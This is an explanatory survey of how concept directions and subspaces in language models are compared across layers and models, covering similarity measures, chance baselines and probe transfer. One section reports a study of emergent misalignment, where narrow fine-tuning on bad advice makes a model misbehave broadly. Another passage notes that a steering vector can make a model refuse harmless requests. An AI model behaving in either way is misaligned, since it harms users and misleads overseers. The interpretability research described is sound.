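# Whether concept subspaces carry over between layers and between language models, and what similarity measures can show

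## Concept subspaces and what it means for two of them to be the same

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Many concepts, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a request is harmful, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Researchers find such directions in one model at a time, and usually at one layer of it. A separate question is whether the same concept has a comparable direction in other layers or models. If it does, engineers could transfer a detector built for a small model to a large one instead of building a new one.

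Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish two versions of the idea that models converge. Weak universality means that separately trained models learn the same algorithms, though the internal forms of those algorithms may differ. Strong universality means that the internal representations themselves approach a shared form. They consider the strong version less well supported. The usual evidence for it is a high score on a similarity measure, but recent studies have found those results fragile, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on what the scores measure.

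### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). A token's activation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space.

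Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stack in a way that most later work has adopted. No layer replaces the vector. Each one reads it through a matrix multiplication, computes something from it (partly by fetching information from other tokens), and adds the result back. The running vector is the residual stream. After layer *ℓ* it equals

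$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell,$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $u_k$ is whatever layer *k* added. Anything a layer writes stays in the sum until some later layer writes the opposite.

### From a concept to a direction to a subspace

Grammatical number makes a convenient example, and it is one of the concepts in Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Do You CARE to Generalize?*. Run many singular phrases ("The boy") and many plural ones ("The boys") through a model and record the activation of the last token at one layer. Average the plural activations, average the singular ones, and subtract:

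$$v = \mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}}.$$

The vector *v* is a concept direction. A common alternative is to train a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as the direction. The two methods can give different directions because the difference of means points from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, while the regression weights point whichever way best separates the groups.

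One direction is often enough for a yes-or-no concept. For concepts with more values, such as the day of the week, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) extend the same method in *MAxBench*. They compute a mean activation for each value, subtract the means pair by pair, stack the differences into a matrix, and use a singular value decomposition to keep the *k* directions along which the differences are largest. The concept subspace is the span of those directions, meaning every point reachable by combining them. Seven days give 21 pairwise differences, but these span at most six dimensions, because all 21 can be computed from the six differences between one day's mean and the others.

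A span passes through the origin, but the concept's activations may lie far from it, and comparing only directions ignores this offset. Appapogu and colleagues tested six concepts in four models and found that subspaces shifted to the concept's mean activation controlled the output more reliably than unshifted ones. Much of the gain came from the shift rather than the choice of directions.

A concept also does not have a unique subspace. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used the text model BERT to turn short biographies into vectors, one per biography, and estimated a subspace for gender in two ways: from the weights of a classifier, and with LEACE, a method designed for erasing a concept. A classifier restricted to either subspace recovered gender as well as one that had the whole vector. But almost no gender information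 remained outside the LEACE subspace, while plenty remained outside the one from the classifier weights, so the two methods had found different subspaces in the same vectors.

The choice of texts matters too. Karlekar and colleagues start from the observation that a direction learned from one style of prompt often fails on another style in the same model. A comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same texts and estimation method for both. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect differences in the texts or method.

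### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers use concept directions for reading and writing. To read a concept, they train a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that predicts the concept from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's *d* numbers, adds a constant, and turns the total into a prediction. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

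A steering vector is a concept direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

with the number α setting the strength. Adding a direction for refusal, for instance, can make a model decline a harmless request. A change of this sort is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, which a probe cannot supply. It is still not a full explanation of the behaviour. As Barez and colleagues caution, the added vector may disturb several features at once or produce the expected output by an unintended route.

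### Why two models have different coordinates

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It can be used to compare the plural directions of two models only if the models' activations have the same number of dimensions, and often they don't. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has activations of 512 numbers, while the larger Pythia-160m has 768. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) had to train a map between the activation spaces of such pairs before they could move a probe or a steering vector from one model to the other.

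Equal widths do not remove the difficulty, because the axes of the residual stream are largely a matter of convention. Let *Q* be a rotation matrix and replace every activation *h* by *hQ*. Then replace every matrix *W* that reads from the stream by $Q^\top W$, and rotate in the same way everything that the layers write. Each reading now gives

$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

exactly what it gave before, since a rotation followed by its reverse does nothing. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for compressing models, state this as a theorem about transformers and call the property computational invariance. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation numerically, to an error of about 10⁻¹⁴. Rotating the activations while leaving the weights alone does change what the model computes.

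The one obstacle is normalisation, which rescales an activation before a layer uses it. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. It usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so *QuaRot* (2024), another compression method, first absorbs those factors into the neighbouring weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and so treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a LayerNorm model therefore needs rewriting in RMSNorm form before the argument applies.

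All of this concerns which rotations are possible, but training might still favour some axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that it does to some extent. However, McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained copies of Pythia-70m differ by what looks like a random rotation.

### An example in three dimensions

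Take two imaginary models of width three and give both the same four phrases. At some layer they produce these activations:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The boy | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) |
| The boys | (5, 1, 2) | (2, 5, 1) |
| The teacher | (1, 4, 2) | (2, 1, 4) |
| The teachers | (5, 4, 2) | (2, 5, 4) |

In model A the plural mean is (5, 2.5, 2) and the singular mean is (1, 2.5, 2), so the concept direction is (4, 0, 0). In model B the means are (2, 5, 2.5) and (2, 1, 2.5), so the direction is (0, 4, 0). The cosine between the two directions is zero. Judged by this cosine alone, the models have nothing in common in how they represent plurals.

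The distance from "The boy" to "The teacher" is 3 in both models, to "The boys" it is 4, and to "The teachers" it is 5. All other distances also match, because model B is model A after a rotation that moves the first coordinate to second place, the second to third, and the third to first. If the next layer of model A detects plurals with the weights (1, 0, 0), the matching layer of model B needs the weights (0, 1, 0). Both layers then output 1 for a singular phrase and 5 for a plural one.

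The cosine of 0 depends on the rotation chosen. A rotation by 60 degrees about the third axis would have given 0.5, and other rotations give anything from −1 to 1. When two models have unrelated coordinates, the raw cosine depends on the choice of axes as well as on what the models have learned.

Steering has the same problem. In model A, adding (4, 0, 0) to the vector for "The boy" gives exactly the vector for "The boys". In model B, the same addition gives (6, 1, 1), which matches none of the four phrases, and the plural detector still returns 1. Rotating the steering vector to (0, 4, 0) before adding it gives model B's vector for "The boys".

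Comparing distances was possible only because both models received the same phrases in the same order. Nearly every comparison across models starts from such paired inputs. They give two matrices, one per model, in which row *i* belongs to the same text. The rows may differ in length between models, but the table of distances or similarities among the rows has the same size for both. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used this approach on 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed each word in fixed sentences such as "Thinking of the following concept: w.", averaged the activations of words that span several tokens, and compared the words' relative positions in each model.

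### Two layers of one model

Concept directions are easier to compare within a single model. All layers add to the same sum, so coordinate 17 at layer 10 is also coordinate 17 at layer 20, and the cosine between concept directions at the two layers has a definite meaning. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) relies on this to track how well a model separates two classes from layer to layer.

Each layer adds its output to a shared sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The plural direction at layer 20 therefore equals the plural direction at layer 10 plus the difference between the average plural and average singular outputs of layers 11 to 20 combined. If those outputs don't depend on grammatical number, the two directions are identical. A high cosine between nearby layers may therefore show only that the concept carried over unchanged. A low cosine between layers is informative,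 unlike one between models, because it means that the layers in between added number-related content in new directions or cancelled some of the existing content.

### Same information, same arrangement, same use

"The two models represent plurals in the same way" can mean that a suitable decoder can extract the same information from both, that both arrange the inputs in the same way, or that both use the information they represent in the same way. Two small changes to model A show how these meanings differ.

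Model C is model A with the second coordinate of every activation multiplied by ten. A probe recovers number exactly as before, and no information about the nouns is lost, but the activations are arranged differently. In model A, the nearest neighbour of "The boy" is "The teacher", at distance 3. In model C, that distance is 30, and the nearest neighbour is "The boys", at distance 4. Later layers could divide the second coordinate by ten, and model C would then also use the information just as model A does. Two models can therefore have the same information and use it in the same way, yet arrange it differently.

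Model D has the same activations as model A, but every later weight applied to the first coordinate is zero. A probe for number still scores perfectly and every distance matches model A, yet model D cannot prefer "The boys are" to "The boys is". The same problem occurs in trained networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features and made two rankings of them, one by their weight in a probe and one by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number that ranked high only for the probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to a parallel in human vision, where an object's category can be decoded from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will classify it.

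The terms used in the literature do not match these three claims exactly. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar for a task when they contain identical information about it. They prove that two representations with the same information about the input are functionally similar for every task that depends only on the input, and that the reverse does not hold. Their definition assumes an ideal reader, which can extract all the information a representation contains. Models A and D are functionally similar in this sense, so despite its name, the term corresponds to same information, not same use. Almudévar and Ortega also show that whether two representations count as similar depends on how flexible the reader is. For example, models A and C are different for a reader that can only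 rotate representations, but identical for one that can also stretch them.

Probes, and learned maps that predict one model's activations from another's, give evidence about whether the information is the same. Arrangement can be compared with measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, or with the angles between subspaces when both lie in one space. Interventions give evidence about use. For example, a researcher can move a steering vector into a second model and check whether that model's output changes as the first model's did. Model stitching, which joins the first layers of one model to the last layers of another through a small trained map, tests partly information and partly use, because the combined model works only if the map can supply the information the later layers use in a form they can process.

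## Overlap between two subspaces and the overlap expected by chance

Principal angles compare two concept subspaces in the same activation space, such as those found at two layers of one model or from two sets of texts at one layer. They are simple to calculate, but estimating the score that two unrelated subspaces would get is harder, because the usual estimate is far too low for real activations.

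### From angles to a single score

One angle describes how two lines through the origin are oriented relative to each other. Two planes need two angles, and two *k*-dimensional subspaces need *k*. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair that gave the first, and so on. *A determinantal point process for column subset selection* (2018) notes that the angles are unique, although different pairs of vectors can give the same angle.

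One matrix product gives all the angles at once. Let *U* and *V* be matrices with *d* rows and *k* columns, where the columns of each are perpendicular unit vectors that span one of the subspaces. Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form *Ux*, and every unit vector in the second has the form *Vy*, where *x* and *y* are unit vectors with *k* entries. The cosine between the two is $x^\top (U^\top V)\,y$, and the largest value this expression can take is the largest singular value of $U^\top V$. *Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) uses this argument to show that the singular values, in order, are the cosines of the principal angles. Subspace overlap is the mean of their squares:

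$$\text{overlap}(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones, and *k* times the score gives a rough count of shared dimensions. When the subspaces differ in size, researchers usually divide by the smaller dimension, so that a line lying inside a plane scores 1.

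Suppose that in three dimensions one plane contains the first two axes, and another contains the first axis but is tilted 60 degrees from the first plane. The principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, their cosines are 1 and 0.5, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. This is slightly below the average overlap of two randomly chosen planes, which is 2/3. The average is this high because two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share at least a line.

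### The chance level for random subspaces

The figure of 2/3 is an instance of a general rule. Fix *U*, and let *V* be a random *k*-dimensional subspace, with every orientation equally likely. The squared length that a unit vector *e* keeps when projected onto *V* is $\lVert V^\top e\rVert^2$. Added up over all *d* coordinate axes, these squared lengths equal the sum of the squared entries of *V*, which is *k*, because *V* has *k* columns of length 1. No axis is special, so each one keeps *k*/*d* on average, and the same holds for any other unit vector. The *k* columns of *U* therefore keep *k* · *k*/*d* in total, and dividing by *k* gives

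$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2\right] = \frac{k}{d}.$$

*Probabilistic Schubert Calculus* (2016) gives the full distribution from which this average comes, a matrix version of the beta distribution. For four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, the average is 0.00078 and the standard deviation is about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.01 is more than thirty standard deviations above this average, although few people would call the subspaces similar.

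The largest cosine, unlike the overlap, measures only the best-matching pair of vectors. For two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a large *d*-dimensional space, it is about $2\sqrt{(k/d)(1-k/d)}$. When *k* is small compared with *d*, this is about twice the root-mean-square cosine, $\sqrt{k/d}$. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) shows that at *k* = *d*/2 the principal angles spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. The overlap is then 1/2, but the largest cosine is close to 1, so even two unrelated subspaces contain a pair of almost identical vectors. A largest cosine near 1 is therefore weak evidence of similarity when the subspaces are large.

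### Why real activations overlap more than random vectors

The derivation assumed that all orientations are equally likely, but activations vary mostly along a few directions. A direction computed from activations, such as a difference between two means, tends to point towards those same few. The subspaces for two unrelated concepts can therefore overlap just because both point towards the high-variance part of the space.

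To put a number on this, let *S* be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Draw two independent vectors *x* and *y* with mean zero and covariance *S*. The average of $(x^\top y)^2$ is tr(*S*²), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the average of $\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert y\rVert^2$ is (tr *S*)². Their expected squared cosine is therefore about

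$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}.$$

The effective dimension, $d_{\text{eff}}$, is also called the participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spread. It equals $d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction.

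Four directions with variances 9, 1, 1 and 1, for example, have an effective dimension of 12²/84, or about 1.7. The formula is only approximate because it replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages. For normally distributed vectors with these variances, the true expected squared cosine is 0.38, while the formula gives 0.58 and the even-variance rule gives 0.25. The formula overstates the expected squared cosine when one direction dominates and becomes accurate when many directions share the variance.

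In a model of width 4,096 whose activations have an effective dimension of 20, two directions drawn uniformly at random have an expected squared cosine of 1/4,096, or 0.00024. Two directions drawn with the activations' covariance have an expected squared cosine of about 1/20, or 0.05, which is 205 times as large. A typical cosine between unrelated concepts would therefore be 0.22 instead of 0.016. The expected overlap between subspaces also rises. If twenty directions share all the variance equally, two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces overlap by 4/20, or 0.2, on average, while the *k*/*d* rule gives 4/4,096, or 0.001.

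The gap may also widen with model size. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the participation ratio of subspaces extracted from eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that it did not rise with model width. If activations in general behave this way, the overlap between unrelated concepts stays the same in wider models while *k*/*d* shrinks. A result stated as "hundreds of times chance" then partly reflects the model's width.

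Effective dimension also depends on whether the mean activation is subtracted first. For embeddings, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that the mean direction dominates the spectrum unless the mean is subtracted. Two subspaces built from uncentred activations may overlap only because both contain a direction close to the mean.

Neuroscientists have controlled for uneven variance by drawing random subspaces according to the covariance of the recorded activity. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* used 10,000 such subspaces to test whether the subspaces active before and during a movement were more nearly orthogonal than expected by chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* applies the same idea with 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces. Both studies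 tested for unusually low alignment. To test whether two subspaces share something, one would look for unusually high alignment relative to the same kind of baseline.

The control takes little compute for language models. To generate a random vector whose covariance is proportional to *S*, one subtracts the mean from a set of activations, multiplies each centered activation by its own random number from a normal distribution, and adds up the results. A set of *k* such vectors spans a covariance-matched subspace.

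### The persona study

A recent study of personas shows that a comparison with random subspaces can establish little. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already has a shared representation of a reckless speaker that such training could draw on. The model has 48 layers and a width of 5,120.

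Nadaf generated one response to each question under neutral instructions, then ran the model over that response twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected only what the model had been told about the writer. Twelve pairs of instructions and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four leading directions of each set formed that domain's persona subspace. Nadaf built subspaces for writing style (such as formal against casual) and for topic in the same way, again with twelve varied pairs each. An earlier version had used a single formal-casual pair in every domain, which made the style subspaces almost identical by construction.

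The table gives the mean overlap across the six pairs of domains. The chance level for random subspaces is 4/5,120 = 0.00078.

| Contrast | Mean overlap between domains | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 |

The six persona values range from 0.479 to 0.545, so the result doesn't depend on a single pair. But the overlaps for style and topic are also hundreds of times larger than expected by chance. Comparison with random subspaces therefore shows that the domains share something in each case, but gives no reason to think that the sharing is special to personas.

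To compare the contrasts, Nadaf pooled the eight subspaces of two types, divided them at random into two groups of four, and recalculated the gap in overlap. The test gave no sign that persona subspaces share more than style subspaces (p = 0.9885). For persona against topic, the p-value was 0.0017, which is lower than an exact test could give. Eight subspaces split into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014. Nadaf notes this limit for a related test in the study, and it seems to apply here too.

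Nadaf also argues that comparing these scores is a mistake. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, so the style subspaces of different domains are only about 25 degrees apart, compared with about 45 degrees for persona and 50 for topic. A high score may only mean that a contrast depends little on subject matter. To test separately whether persona is just a kind of style, Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional core for each contrast and measured the overlap between cores. Persona overlapped style by 0.182 and topic by 0.097, both below a limit of 0.30 set in advance.

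The overlap of 0.182 is still 117 times the chance level for random eight-dimensional subspaces. Nadaf reads 657 times chance as evidence that the persona subspaces share a core, and 117 times chance as evidence that persona and style are mostly distinct. Both readings are reasonable, but only because they can be compared with other measured overlaps. An overlap of 0.182 amounts to about one and a half shared dimensions out of eight, which fits Nadaf's observation that only one or two of the eight cosines are appreciable.

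The evidence that the persona subspace matters for behaviour comes from interventions. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. This control has the same weakness as the geometric one. A random four-dimensional subspace carries less than 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing it disturbs the model very little. Nadaf acknowledges not running a control matched on how much the model uses the subspace.

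### Random baselines matched in dimension

Other studies from 2026 also compare learned subspaces with random ones of the same dimension, and have similar limits. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) extracted two-dimensional subspaces for five categories of request that models refuse, such as requests for pirated material or help with scams. The average overlap between different categories was 0.667 in Llama-3-8B, 0.332 in Mistral-7B and 0.266 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0006 for random subspaces.

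Sharma and colleagues calculated those figures after removing the two directions that correlated best with a general decision to refuse or comply. They suspected that this decision was present in every category and made the subspaces look alike. After the removal, the average overlap fell from 0.833 to 0.667 in Llama, but rose slightly in Gemma (from 0.246 to 0.266) and Mistral (from 0.301 to 0.332). On these averages, a common decision signal explains part of the overlap in Llama and none of it in the other two. Comparing the overlaps with the random baseline could not have shown this, because the baseline is the same before and after the removal.

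*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 arithmetic concepts, such as digits and carries, in three models of width 4,096. It counted two concepts as overlapping when the smallest principal angle between their subspaces was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for 1,000 random pairs of the same dimensions. Matching the dimensions was essential because the concept subspaces had a median of nine dimensions and a maximum of 199. In this space, the smallest angle between two random nine-dimensional subspaces is about 85 degrees, while between two random 199-dimensional subspaces it is about 65 degrees.

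Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs passed the test. Much of this follows from arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the final digit 1 and the carry of 2, so a subspace for one of these quantities will also capture the others. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed related concepts from the activations and refitted the geometric shape, such as a helix, that each concept's values had formed. They credited a concept with its own shape only if the evidence for that shape became stronger after this. That happened in 19% of 1,330 cases, and they classed the other 81% as inherited from related concepts. The rule is strict, and the result depends on which related concepts they listed.

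The choice of starting point can also raise overlap above the random baseline. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B to carry the quantities in questions about months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They compared the mean cosine between these subspaces with that of 1,000 random 16-dimensional pairs. Random pairs have an expected mean cosine of about 0.05 but a mean squared cosine of 0.004, so the two scores need separate baselines. Training started from directions within the leading components that held at least 90% of the variance, and confining the subspaces to this smaller region would have raised their overlap above the random level before any training. The better evidence for a shared addition mechanism is that inserting the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months tends to produce "February",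 the answer expected if the mechanism is shared.

### Which controls to use

The first four controls below are baselines, in order from least to most demanding. The last supplies a ceiling.

| Control | How to build it | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | Draw *k* directions with all orientations equally likely | Whether the overlap exceeds coincidence in an evenly filled space |
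| Covariance-matched subspaces | Draw *k* directions with the activations' covariance | Whether it exceeds what high-variance directions produce |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the concept labels at random and repeat the whole extraction | Whether it exceeds what the method and sample size produce |
| Unrelated concepts | Apply the same method to other concepts in similar texts | Whether it is specific to this concept |
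| Two halves of the data | Extract the same concept separately from each half | How high the overlap could go, given the noise |

Shuffling labels is closely related to covariance matching. If a researcher assigns "singular" and "plural" to phrases at random and subtracts the group means, the resulting direction has a covariance proportional to *S*. Shuffling is the more thorough control because it also repeats every later step, including any choice of dimension. Those steps can greatly change the chance level. When Nadaf compared how three kinds of harmful fine-tuning had shifted a model's activations, the chance level for random directions was 0.014. Random weight changes put through the same processing gave 0.11, because subtracting a common component left related remainders. The real score was 0.90.

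The two subspaces need independent label shuffles. If both layers get the same false labels for the same texts, the residual stream can carry the same accidental difference from one layer to the next, and the control score will be too high. Shuffling which texts are paired is a separate control, used to test whole-representation measures.

Comparisons with other concepts test whether an overlap is specific to the concept under study. An overlap of 0.6 between the plural directions at two layers is unremarkable if the plural direction at one layer overlaps the past-tense direction at the other by 0.5. It helps to include several concepts, some of them close to the one under study, because the same-concept overlap can easily exceed the overlap with a single distant concept.

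Estimation noise lowers overlap, which is why agreement between halves of the data matters. Sharma and colleagues re-extracted each category's subspace from resampled versions of its 60 training requests. At the layer they tested, a category's subspace overlapped with its own re-estimates by 0.686 in Llama, 0.402 in Gemma and 0.331 in Mistral. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because these values are at least 700 times the random level. But in Mistral, the average overlap between *different* categories over the last twelve layers was 0.332, about the same as the overlap between a category's subspace and its own re-estimates. Resampled sets also share many of the same texts, so two separate halves would probably agree even less. With estimates this noisy, an overlap of 0.33 between two layers could occur even if the concept's subspace had not changed.

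## One concept followed through the layers of one model

Within one model, researchers can compare a concept's directions at two layers without fitting a map between the layers. Studies from 2026 find that these directions often differ a lot, even when a probe can decode the concept at both layers. The model may have re-encoded the concept, later layers may have added something related to it, or the estimated direction at one layer may be poor.

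### Two tests and why they can disagree

The simpler test is to compute the difference between class means at every layer, using the same texts and token position throughout, and take the cosine between these directions for each pair of layers.

The other standard test is probe transfer. A researcher trains a probe on activations from one layer and applies it, with its weights unchanged, to activations from another. Doing this for all pairs gives a table with a row for each training layer and a column for each test layer. The diagonal shows how well each probe works on its own layer. The fair comparison for any other entry is the diagonal entry in the same column, because that probe was trained on the test layer.

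The cosine gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, whereas a probe's predictions depend only on directions along which the activations vary. Suppose two probes have weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, and *S* is the covariance matrix of the activations at the test layer. The correlation between their predictions is

$$\frac{w_a^\top S\, w_b}{\sqrt{(w_a^\top S\, w_a)(w_b^\top S\, w_b)}}.$$

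If activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their predictions have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report a milder case of this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks while playing seven personas, and trained a probe for each persona to predict how strongly it preferred each task. At one layer, the average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.09. Yet a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44, and for every pair the correlation was higher than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain. Each probe had 5,376 weights but only 4,000 training tasks, so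 many different weight vectors could have fitted the training data about equally well.

A probe can also fail at a later layer even when the cosine is 1. If the layers in between add the same constant to every activation along the concept direction, the difference between class means doesn't change, but all the probe's outputs shift. If they shift past its threshold, its accuracy drops to chance. Refitting the probe's intercept fixes this, as does scoring the probe by correlation. Later layers can also add unrelated content along the direction. The class means then stay the same distance apart, but the classes overlap more and the probe makes more mistakes.

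### How much directions change with depth

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, including negation, plurality and sarcasm, through 29 models. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence expressed the concept and the other did not. At every layer, Henry computed the difference between the two class means at the last token, along with a separation score, which is the distance between the means divided by the spread within the classes. The layers between the dips on either side of a peak in this score count as a region in which the concept forms. Together, these regions cover the whole depth of the model, and a concept has 2.2 of them on average.

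Henry then compared the direction at the first layer of each region with the direction at its last layer. The mean cosine over 493 combinations of concept and model was 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Even in the most stable model, Qwen2.5-3B, the mean was 0.489.

The figure of 0.285 depends partly on where the regions begin and end. Wider regions had lower cosines (r = −0.53), so dividing the layers more finely would have shown less change in the same models. The largest change between neighbouring layers hardly depends on region width and corresponds to a cosine of about 0.62. Henry also used absolute values of the cosines, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no change.

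In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways. Some came from instructions to take risks in a card game, some from the model's own choices in such games, and others from descriptions of bold or cautious people. In all four models they tested, which had 28 to 34 layers, the absolute cosine between a vector and its version two layers away was about 0.5. Eight layers away, it was close to the level for random directions.

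Unlike the others, one vector still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at a distance of 14 to 16 layers. Kocielnik and colleagues made it by asking the model to play risk-seeking and cautious characters and averaging activations over its responses, 120 for each type of character. Most of the other vectors used activations from the last token of a prompt. The averaging may have reduced noise, or it may have favoured content that the model maintains while writing. We can't tell which from this comparison, because the texts differed as well.

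Gilg and colleagues found more stability. They trained preference probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, from 3% to 95% of the way through the model. The probes fell into an early group (layers 2 to 17) and a late group (layers 29 to 59). Within the late group, the cosine between any two probes was at least 0.5, and between neighbouring ones it was usually above 0.8. Early probes were close to orthogonal to late ones. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe also worked almost as well at other late layers as at its own, but probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers.

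A cosine of 0.5 is fairly high for these probes. When Gilg and colleagues retrained the layer 32 probe without one of their five sources of tasks, its cosine with the original ranged from 0.705 to 0.959. Changing the training tasks could therefore change the direction about as much as moving several layers away. Probes could also predict preferences at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6, so the first appearance of the information does not fully explain why the direction changed in the first half of the model.

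### Re-encoding, addition or noise

The cosine between a concept's directions at two layers can be low even if the model has kept the earlier direction and only added to it. Let $v_a$ be the difference between class means at the earlier layer and $v_b$ the difference at the later one, neither scaled to length 1. Then $v_b = v_a + u$, where $u$ comes from the layers in between. If $u$ is perpendicular to $v_a$, the cosine between $v_a$ and $v_b$ is the length of $v_a$ divided by the length of $v_b$. A cosine of 0.285 could then mean that $v_b$ is about 3.5 times as long as $v_a$, with all of $v_a$ still present.

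A more direct measure is the fraction of the earlier difference that remains,

$$c = \frac{v_a^\top v_b}{\lVert v_a\rVert^2}.$$

The value of *c* is 1 if the earlier difference is intact and 0 if later layers have cancelled it. Henry and Kocielnik and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 at each layer, which removes the information needed to calculate *c*. Their cosines could therefore come from either a model that erases the old direction or one that keeps it and adds a larger new component.

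Noise also lowers the cosine. If the errors at the two layers are independent, dividing the observed cosine by $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$ roughly corrects for it, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the cosines between estimates from two halves of the data at each layer. Henry measured this agreement at the layer where separation peaks and found an average of 0.970 in seven models, though only 0.760 in gemma-2-2b. There is no such figure for the first layer of a region, where the concept is often weaker. Noise alone would explain the 0.285 only if the agreement at the first layer were about 0.08. Agreement could be that low for some concepts in the model's first layers, where the last token has received little information from the rest of the sentence, but an average that low over all regions is unlikely.

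The risk-taking vectors are more prone to this problem, since one of them came from comparing just 16 game situations with 16 others. But vectors made by different methods were similar when taken from the same layer. The average cosine between two vectors that affected the same kind of output (the model's behaviour or its description of itself) was 0.41 higher than between vectors that affected different kinds. A typical vector was therefore closer to one made by another method at the same layer than to the vector its own method produced eight layers away, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

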